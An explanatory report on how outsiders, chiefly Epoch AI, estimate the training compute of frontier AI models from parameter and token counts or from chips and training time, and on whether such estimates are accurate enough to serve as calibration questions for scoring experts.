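# Outside estimates of frontier AI training compute as answers for scoring experts

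## Training compute, outside estimates and calibration questions

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of leading models can calculate it from their own records, but most keep it private. Most published figures are therefore estimates by outsiders, and most of those come from one research institute, Epoch AI.

The accuracy of outside estimates of training compute matters to people who rely on expert forecasts about AI. A common way to decide how far to trust an expert is to ask some questions whose answers the organiser already has and score the responses. The compute used to train recent models seems a natural subject for such questions, provided the estimates are accurate enough to score experts against.

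### What the number counts

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The European Union's AI Act defines it more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step. *Estimation*, the methods page for Epoch AI's database, counts that step as two FLOP, as chip makers do when they rate their products.

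FLOP/s measures hardware speed as the number of such operations per second. It relates to FLOP as speed does to distance. Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, has a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one V100 at full speed would perform 125 × 10^12 × 86,400, or about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, in a day. It would take roughly 2,500 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers use thousands of faster chips at once. The spelling adds to the confusion because many writers, including Pinsent Masons, use "FLOPS" for the total, while engineers use it for the rate.

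A language model's training compute depends largely on how many parameters it has and how many tokens it processes in training. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in which developers count training text. The model uses its parameters in calculations on each token, so more of either means more compute. Mixture-of-experts models use only a share of their parameters for any one token, so their compute depends on the number of these active parameters.

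Training also comes in stages. In pre-training, the first stage and traditionally by far the largest, the model learns from a huge body of general data. Post-training is the later training that shapes its behaviour. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones.

Compute figures are hard to compare on an ordinary scale. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" above 10^23 FLOP, and the largest training run in its summary of findings is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. On a chart with even spacing, a model at the threshold would be almost indistinguishable from zero. A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten (an order of magnitude) the same distance, which puts the two figures 3.7 orders of magnitude apart.

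Errors in these estimates also multiply. Someone who is unsure how many chips a developer used, and for how long, has to combine the two uncertainties by multiplying them, and might then describe the estimate as "right to within a factor of three". For an estimate of 10^25 FLOP, this means a range from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale but not on a linear one. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the most advanced language models has grown roughly 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, so a factor of three is equivalent to about eight months of growth.

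### Why anyone needs the figure

That growth rate is calculated from estimates for individual models, and other projections rely on it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from Grok 3, released in February 2025, which was the first model in its data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating from past trends, the paper projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528 models.

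Regulators also use training compute, because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do and developers can know it early. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the presumption can be rebutted. The Commission can change that threshold as technology changes. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. Developers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, which the higher threshold is used to identify. Because this notice goes to the Commission, outsiders still have to estimate which models exceed 10^25 FLOP.

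### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish yearly, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they make public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and several companies revealed their training FLOP for the first time in the reports they wrote for the 2024 edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fell to 40.69 across 13 companies, and that training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies were most opaque.

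Some of that drop occurred because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added new companies, including xAI, which scored 14. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, provides cleaner evidence of a decline in disclosure. It reported training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training run in the 2025 edition, and neither is a contender for the largest run in the world.

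The gap appears to have widened since then at the top of the field. For *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), Costa assembled records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and checked which had a training-compute value from either the developer or an outside estimator. All 35 open-weight systems (those whose parameters anyone can download) had one. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the systems partly for the records an earlier analysis needed, so the percentages don't carry over to the whole field. But the difference between open and closed systems is so large that a different selection would probably shrink it rather than remove it.

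Open-weight developers are not very candid either. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, October 2026) is the most recent evidence. It audits the documents for 41 releases from 17 model families, excluding closed models. Of these releases, 27 are open-weight and 14 also have training code and data resources available. Ul Islam and Zaman scored each release on 24 pre-training indicators from the 2025 transparency index. ChatGPT coded the releases first, and both authors then checked every decision against the documents.

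The mean score was 8.90 out of 24 and the median was 6. Open-weight releases averaged 5.19 and the more fully open group averaged 16.07, partly because of how the groups were defined. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed level 7 times. Individual indicators changed more often than the total scores did, with 38 losses and 28 gains. The four indicators that concern compute had ten losses and six gains. Releases from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell from 6 points to 3 over six entries.

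Ul Islam and Zaman credited only 2 of the 41 releases with disclosing the amount of compute used in the final training run, but their requirement was strict. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 states a pre-training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and it got no credit because it does not explain how Meta arrived at that figure. Other reports gave chip-hours or a budget without enough detail to qualify. A "loss" on Ul Islam and Zaman's scale means that the later documents fell short of the requirement, which can happen even if the developer withdrew nothing.

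Every open-weight system in Costa's sample has a compute value, although few releases earn credit for stating one, because compute can be estimated from the parameter count and the size of the training data. Ul Islam and Zaman credited 37 of the 41 releases for disclosing the size of their training data. Anyone can count the parameters of a downloadable model, and someone with both numbers can get a fair estimate of compute by multiplication. For closed models, both numbers are often unavailable. The outside estimates are therefore best for models that are already well documented and weakest, where they exist at all, for the commercial systems that most forecasts are about.

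### Epoch AI and its database

Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, tracks the development of AI through data. Its database of AI models grew out of a report on compute trends and includes models dating back to 1950. As of the 24 November 2026 update listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the database held over 3,700 models. Anyone may download it and reuse it with credit.

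Epoch AI's staff find models through literature reviews, conference proceedings, news, reader suggestions and a weekly automated search for new releases. They aim to add major models within two weeks of release. The collection centers on models that Epoch AI calls notable because they advanced the state of the art, drew more than 1,000 citations, reached a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to develop or had clear historical importance.

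If a developer has published a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise, its staff estimate the compute from the model's design and data, from the chips used and how long they ran, or, in harder cases, from the model's scores on standard tests. They label each entry with its level of uncertainty. Many models have no estimate because too little is public. For 2023, Epoch AI had compute values for 44 of the 70 notable base models it counted.

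No other organisation appears to publish a series of independent estimates comparable to Epoch AI's. Costa took the compute values in the audit from Epoch AI and from Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run global trends, and used release reports where appropriate. Our World in Data adapts its compute series from Epoch AI's data, so agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm either. An organiser who doubts one of Epoch AI's figures can look for a developer's statement or an analyst's one-off estimate, but will often find neither.

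### Calibration questions and the classical model

Engineers and risk analysts have long tested experts with questions whose answers are known. The best-known method is the "classical model" of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. An organisation needs numbers that nobody can measure, such as the chance that a dam will fail, so it asks a panel of experts to estimate them. Besides these target questions, the experts answer calibration questions, or seed questions, from the same field. *Expert Elicitation*, an article on the method, defines seed questions as items that "have observed true values".

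Experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each quantity. They think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first number and a 5% chance of exceeding the third; the second is their median. For example, an expert might answer 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for a model's training compute. These numbers divide the scale into four bins, to which the expert has in effect assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organiser then checks which bin contains the reference value, the figure used as the true answer. A reference value of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP falls in the third bin.

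One such result is very little evidence about the expert. Over 20 questions, though, the reference values should fall into a well-calibrated expert's four bins about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. If eight of them lie outside the outer quantiles, the expert's intervals were far too narrow. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a calibration score, which measures how well the pattern fits the stated probabilities, and an information score, which rewards distributions that are concentrated rather than vague. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight when averaging the panel's answers to the target questions. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

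Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels, on subjects from volcanoes to option trading. In 27 of them, the weighted combination scored strictly better than both a plain average and the best single expert. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Cooke and Goossens note that forecasting techniques do better on the data used to set them up than on fresh data. They also insist that calibration questions come from the experts' own field, because performance on almanac questions (general-knowledge trivia) does not predict performance there. This supports asking AI experts about training compute.

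The method also requires seed variables, which Cooke and Goossens describe as those "for which the true values are available post hoc". Most users of the method can take that availability for granted. In a property investment study that Cooke and Goossens describe, the seeds were office rent indices for Dutch cities, and the organisers looked them up because they were published every quarter. Nobody outside the developer can look up the compute of a closed model this way. Cooke and Goossens consider a problem suited to expert judgment when related theories and measurements exist but people cannot in practice measure the quantity itself. For outsiders, the compute of a closed model fits that description rather well, so it looks more like a target question than a calibration question.

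A wrong reference value can reverse two experts' scores. Suppose training a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the published estimate is 2 × 10^25, too low by a factor of three. One expert gives a 90% interval from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26, which contains the true value, but the organiser marks it as a miss because it excludes the estimate. A second expert's interval, from 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25, counts as a hit even though it excludes the true value. Over a set of questions, such errors would shift weight from the better expert to the worse one, and the organiser would have no way to notice as long as the developer keeps its figure private.

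## Estimates from parameter and token counts

Anyone who knows a language model's parameter count and how many tokens it processed in training can estimate its training compute with one formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model reads a token and predicts the next one. The computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations. The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for generating code, explains why this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. At each layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of these calculations takes about as many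 operations as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations to the first two.

For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. This agreement is weak evidence for the formula because the table's figures may not be independent of it. Those for the largest versions of two Google DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, match the formula's results to three digits, which suggests they were calculated with it.

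### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it, because attention multiplies the representations of tokens by each other rather than by parameters. *CWM* gives the missing operations per token as 6 × sequence length × width × layers, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, omits attention because it usually takes less than 10% of the compute. The share is larger for small models and long sequences. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software, reports that attention took 18.8% of the compute, by an exact count, for a model with half a billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens.

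The formula can also overestimate compute. Epoch AI counted the operations in the original 2017 transformer, the design behind modern language models, layer by layer and got 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. That model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, more than a third too high. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that convert words into numbers, because looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Such tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters in today's large models.

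"Tokens" in the formula means tokens processed, which can exceed the number in the dataset, so Epoch AI multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of passes. If a developer trains a model on a dataset of 5 trillion tokens three times, the model processes 15 trillion. An outsider who assumed a single pass would underestimate the compute by a factor of three.

The largest error comes from using the total parameter count for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its component networks. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the active count and gets 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total count would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 31 times as much, and would wrongly put the model above the AI Act's 10^25 threshold.

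### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an easier case because it is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from its parameter count and dataset size, and calls the estimate "high-precision". Meta gives the same figure for its compute budget without explaining it, and may also have multiplied parameters by tokens rather than measured the compute from its records.

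The correction for attention is small here. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 126 layers and a width of 16,384 for the model. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention would add about 1.0 × 10^11 operations per token to the 2.43 × 10^12 that the parameters account for. This 4% increase would raise the total to 3.95 × 10^25. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, the increase would be 67%, so leaving out attention matters more for models trained largely on long sequences.

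Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the inputs are public. The main alternative estimates compute from the chips used and how long they ran, and it usually requires a guess at utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieved. Utilization in large runs is typically between 30% and 50%, so that guess alone can change the answer by a factor of 1.7. No input to the Llama calculation is that uncertain, and the result doesn't depend on which chips Meta used.

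### GPT-5 and guessed inputs

OpenAI has not published a parameter or token count for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. An estimate that circulated under Epoch AI's name that year assumed about 100 billion active parameters and at least 30 trillion tokens, possibly several times more, which gave about 3 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training. The estimate added between 10% and 200% of that figure for reinforcement learning. The median total was near 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with the true figure probably below 10^26.

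Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) makes only the comparison in its title and gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5, so an organiser can't cite it for a reference value of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The stated inputs leave part of the calculation unstated. With 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes 50 trillion tokens at the same parameter count, and reinforcement learning must then add about 67% more compute to reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

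Some evidence supports the guesses about tokens and reinforcement learning. Alibaba trained its open-weight Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to *ÜberWeb*, so 30 trillion is a reasonable minimum for OpenAI. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of training tenfold every four months, which is consistent with the higher range for GPT-5.

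The table below shows the effect of changing one guess at a time, starting from 100 billion active parameters, 50 trillion tokens and 67% for reinforcement learning. The minimum token count and the range for reinforcement learning come from the estimate. The other limits are illustrative: half and double the starting parameter count, and a reading of "several times more" tokens as five times.

| Guess | Range | Total training compute (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
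|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 50 billion to 200 billion | 2.5 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.0 |
| Tokens | 30 trillion to 150 trillion | 3.0 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% to 200% of pre-training | 3.3 × 10^25 to 9.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 |

Within these ranges, the token count affects the result most, and mostly upward, because 30 trillion is a minimum. At 150 trillion tokens, the total passes 10^26 FLOP even if the other two guesses are right. The parameter count would matter more than the token count if it could be wrong by more than a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. The total is about 10^25 FLOP with all three guesses at their lowest values and 5.4 × 10^26 with all three at their highest. Both extremes are unlikely because each would require all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction.

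A different account of how OpenAI built GPT-5 leads to a similar compute estimate. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the GPT-5 series uses the same base model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. If so, its pre-training compute would be the same as GPT-4o's, which Epoch AI puts between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP (10th to 90th percentile). The estimate of 3 × 10^25 for GPT-5 is well inside that range. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25, the same as Llama 3.1 405B, but labels the figure "low-precision" because it comes from test scores.

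### Inferring size from price and speed

Outsiders can roughly estimate a closed model's size from its speed and price. To produce each token, chips fetch the active parameters from memory and calculate with them, so a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run on the same hardware. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used this to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo ran at up to 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

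Erdil then modelled how fast and at what cost Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per hour each, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a model about one-eighth the size of GPT-4. Assuming GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion, but warned that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15 per million output tokens. A very efficient operator might have been able to serve even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money, but Erdil assumed that Anthropic was charging a substantial markup, which implied a smaller model, and guessed 400 billion parameters.

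With this method, a price cut that comes from a lower markup can look like a smaller model. The method also relies on the 1.8 trillion parameter figure for GPT-4, and any error in that figure carries over to the GPT-4o estimate. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Erdil's numbers are total parameter counts, so using them in the compute formula also requires guessing what share of the parameters is active.

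Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, says that parameter counts inferred from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know the hardware or how many requests a company processes together. Li instead measured how many obscure facts a model knows, since a model can't work out such facts and has to store them in its parameters. Li tested models on 1,400 questions, such as the founding years of little-known institutions, and excluded 89 ambiguous or faulty ones from the scoring. Across 93 open-weight models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

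Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval was about a factor of 3.2 either way, which Li acknowledges is wider than the uncertainty from price and speed. Refusals can also distort the estimates. The method puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, a drop Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often.

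The two methods agree only roughly. GPT-4o's score on Li's questions falls between those of models that Li estimates at 313 billion and 471 billion parameters, or about twice Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o. That difference is within both methods' margins of error. But GPT-4 scored only 3.2 points higher than GPT-4o, which would make it 1.6 times as large on Li's curve, while Erdil estimates that it is eight times as large.

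Li estimates that GPT-5 in its reasoning mode has 2.0 trillion total parameters, with a 90% interval from 614 billion to 6.3 trillion. This is consistent with the guess of 100 billion active parameters, or 5% of the total, since Trinity Large uses only 3%. But it doesn't narrow that guess much. Total parameters predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did, so the method mainly measures total parameters, while the compute formula uses active ones.

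Other researchers estimate only a minimum size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) tests how well a model can continue famous texts, such as religious works and classic literature, that almost every developer trains on. How much a model can memorise depends on its total parameters, so good recall rules out a very small model but sets no upper limit on size.

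Estimates this imprecise can leave even a simple forecast unresolved. In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of leading models, which he identified as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Li's interval for GPT-5 extends well above and well below 1.8 trillion parameters, so scorers can't use it to decide whether GPT-5 counts for or against the forecast.

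Price and speed give no information about the token count. A known parameter count isn't enough to determine it either, because developers train models of a given size on very different numbers of tokens. Chinchilla was trained on about 19 tokens per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B on 39, and Qwen3-8B on 4,500. Qwen3-8B's ratio is so high because Alibaba trained this small model on the same 36 trillion tokens as the larger Qwen3 models. The GPT-5 estimate implies about 500 tokens per active parameter, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether that is right.

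## Estimates from chips and training time

An outsider who knows nothing about a model's size or training data can still estimate its compute from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × training time in seconds

The number of chips times their peak speed is the most arithmetic the cluster could do in a second. Utilization is well below 100% in real runs because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

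Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI said that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one V100 chip for 2,500 days or of 2,500 chips for one day. At 30% utilization:

2,500 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the 2,500 figure. Epoch AI assumed the utilization, and assuming 50% instead would have given 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. It also assumed that OpenAI trained the model with 16-bit numbers. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and the V100 reaches 125 trillion FLOP/s only in a 16-bit format. MedBERT's developers trained the medical model on one V100 for a week but didn't report the number format. Epoch AI says the format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

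### Where the inputs come from

Peak speed is the easiest input to find because chip makers publish it. Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and at half that with 16-bit numbers. An analyst who knows the chip but picks the wrong number format is off by a factor of two. If the developer doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI may guess it from the company and year. For a Google model, for example, it would assume Google's own current chip at the time.

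The number of chips may come from a paper, a leak or an executive's remark. Analysts can also track data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, but these sources show what a site contains, and the dates are often uncertain. xAI's first Colossus site, near Memphis, had 100,000 chips running in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that another 100,000 were running by February 2025. It estimates that 40% to 95% of the second batch was probably in use at the end of 2024, for a total of 140,000 to 195,000 chips, so the high end is 1.4 times the low end.

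Training time is often vaguer. Epoch AI notes that some developers say only that training took "months". If that could mean two to six months, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of three. Epoch AI's analysis of the leading language models since 2020 had training time estimates for just 38 models.

Utilization figures are even scarcer, and Epoch AI had them for only 22 models when it studied why training compute was growing. For most other models, analysts choose a value from the usual range of 30% to 50%, based on similar models from the same period. Utilization rose by about 10% a year among the 22 models, so a value from an older run may be slightly low for a newer one.

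Taking the other inputs from older runs is riskier. The same study found that the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year and training time by about 1.5. Someone who takes both from a leading model released a year earlier would typically underestimate compute by a factor of 2.6, even if they identify the chip correctly.

### GPT-4

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggests that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The A100 is the Nvidia generation before the H100, with a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. With 95 days and 33% utilization, the formula gives:

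25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.33 × (95 × 86,400) = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same total, which it also estimated from hardware and training time. The 33% here is the utilization that gives that total at the middle of the reported range of training days.

The table below changes one input at a time. The range for chips is illustrative, since the leak gives only a round number.

| Input | Range | Training compute (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
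|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 to 30,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 |
| Training time | 90 to 100 days | 2.0 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 |
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 1.9 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 |

The result is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP with every input at its lowest value and 4.0 × 10^25 with every input at its highest. Even the low figure is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The range is much narrower than the one for GPT-5.

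But these ranges assume that the leak is genuine. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of its least certain category, Speculative, because the training time and hardware come from secondhand reports. If those reports are wrong, the true figure could lie well outside the table's ranges. Finding the same numbers elsewhere is little reassurance, because they may come from the same source. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, also gives a training time of 90 to 100 days, but took it from Epoch AI's database.

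### Grok 3

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disclosed more about its hardware than OpenAI did, though mostly in remarks rather than technical reports. Epoch AI estimates 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 2 and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. It bases these figures on training time, available hardware, published materials, and statements from xAI and Musk.

xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s with Oracle, a cloud provider. At 30% to 50% utilization with 16-bit numbers, those chips would need about five to eight weeks to perform 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a plausible length for a training run.

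Musk announced in January 2025 that Grok 3 had finished pre-training "with 10X more compute than Grok 2". Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that xAI had used the roughly 100,000 H100s at Colossus. If all of them trained Grok 3 for four months, from September to early January, the formula gives 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization and 5.1 × 10^26 at 50%. Epoch AI's figure corresponds to about 45% utilization.

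Musk's "10X" comparison of Grok 3 with Grok 2 implies a lower number than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, but its Grok 3 estimate is 15 times its Grok 2 estimate. Post-training may explain the gap, since Musk was talking only about pre-training. He may also have been rounding loosely, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. xAI hasn't published enough to show which explanation is right.

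### Grok 4

The estimate for Grok 4 builds on the one for Grok 3. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It used "known details" about Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. Epoch AI warned that xAI's public statements are "often vague" and that both the chip-hours and the FLOP figure are significantly uncertain.

The chip-hours and the FLOP figure are hard to reconcile. At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would provide 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 3 implies 57% utilization. The usual range of 30% to 50% would give only 2.6 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26. The figures would be consistent if xAI did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, because 5 × 10^26 is only 29% of the chips' 8-bit peak. Epoch AI may also have derived the two figures from separate assumptions, which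 could explain the mismatch.

Epoch AI's chip-hours for Grok 4 are also hard to reconcile with the simple calculation for Grok 3. In four months, 100,000 chips provide 288 million chip-hours, more than Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. Epoch AI scaled its Grok 4 estimate up from Grok 3, so it must have assumed that training Grok 3 took fewer than 288 million chip-hours, with more arithmetic done in each one than in the simple calculation.

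Epoch AI also estimated that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million. It calculated both from the 246 million chip-hours, so they don't corroborate the compute estimate. If the chip-hours figure is 50% too high, the electricity and cost estimates are too.

### The largest known training run

Grok 4 still appears to be the largest training run with a compute estimate in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI called it the largest known run in a September 2026 summary of its findings. That summary was partly out of date. It listed a site with the computing power of 700,000 H100s as the largest data centre, but Epoch AI's documentation from the same month implies that Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, had the equivalent of about 1.1 million. However, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, includes the newer data-centre figures and doesn't mention a larger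 training run either.

No closed model from 2026 appears to have an estimate. Costa found none in a sample that ran to 12 August. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP doesn't cover later months, since its newest entries date from mid-2025, and it omits even Grok 4.

Grok 4's position is weak evidence of which run is the largest. Its estimate is only about 9% above Grok 3's, far less than the error in either, so even the order of those two is uncertain. A larger run may well have finished without an estimate. If compute for the leading models kept growing 5 times a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Growth may have been slower. In 2025, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he didn't expect another pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. The word "another" allows for a claim, which Transformer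 calls dubious, that xAI had already done one.

xAI's own next models could overtake Grok 4. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI, said in a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2. That was in May. On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 5 should surpass a leading rival within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He also said that another model, Grok 4.8, had finished pre-training. The report gives no compute figure for either model.

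### Why total chips don't reveal one run

Data on how many chips each company has is improving, and may seem like a way to fill these gaps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It converts different chips into the equivalent number of H100s.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
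|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI's total is well supported. The company disclosed that its computing capacity drew 1.9 GW of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales over time. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6% of the first result. The total for Google DeepMind is less certain. Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and other products, so Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share, which it put between about a third and two-thirds.

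But even an exact total for OpenAI's fleet would not determine the compute of a single run. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, the whole fleet could perform about 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A run that used 1% of the fleet for that time would take 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the circulating estimate for GPT-5. A run that used 10% would take 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. The top of Epoch AI's interval for the fleet is only 1.7 times the bottom, so uncertainty about the share used affects the estimate for a run far more than uncertainty about the total.

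Outsiders know a little about that share. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If both patterns held, OpenAI's final runs together used less than a quarter of its capacity. This is an upper limit, and it doesn't show how OpenAI divided the compute for final runs among models or how long each model took to train.

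You made a similar argument about GPT-5 to Transformer. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. OpenAI could in principle have done such a run, but it would have had to take around half its chips away from experiments and users for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible".

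Knowing which cluster a developer used narrows the range of possible training compute, but the developer may have used only part of it. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train leading models there. The largest run it disclosed the next year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, so an estimate that assumed the whole cluster would have been about three times too high. Epoch AI concludes that Meta may never have used the whole cluster for one full run.

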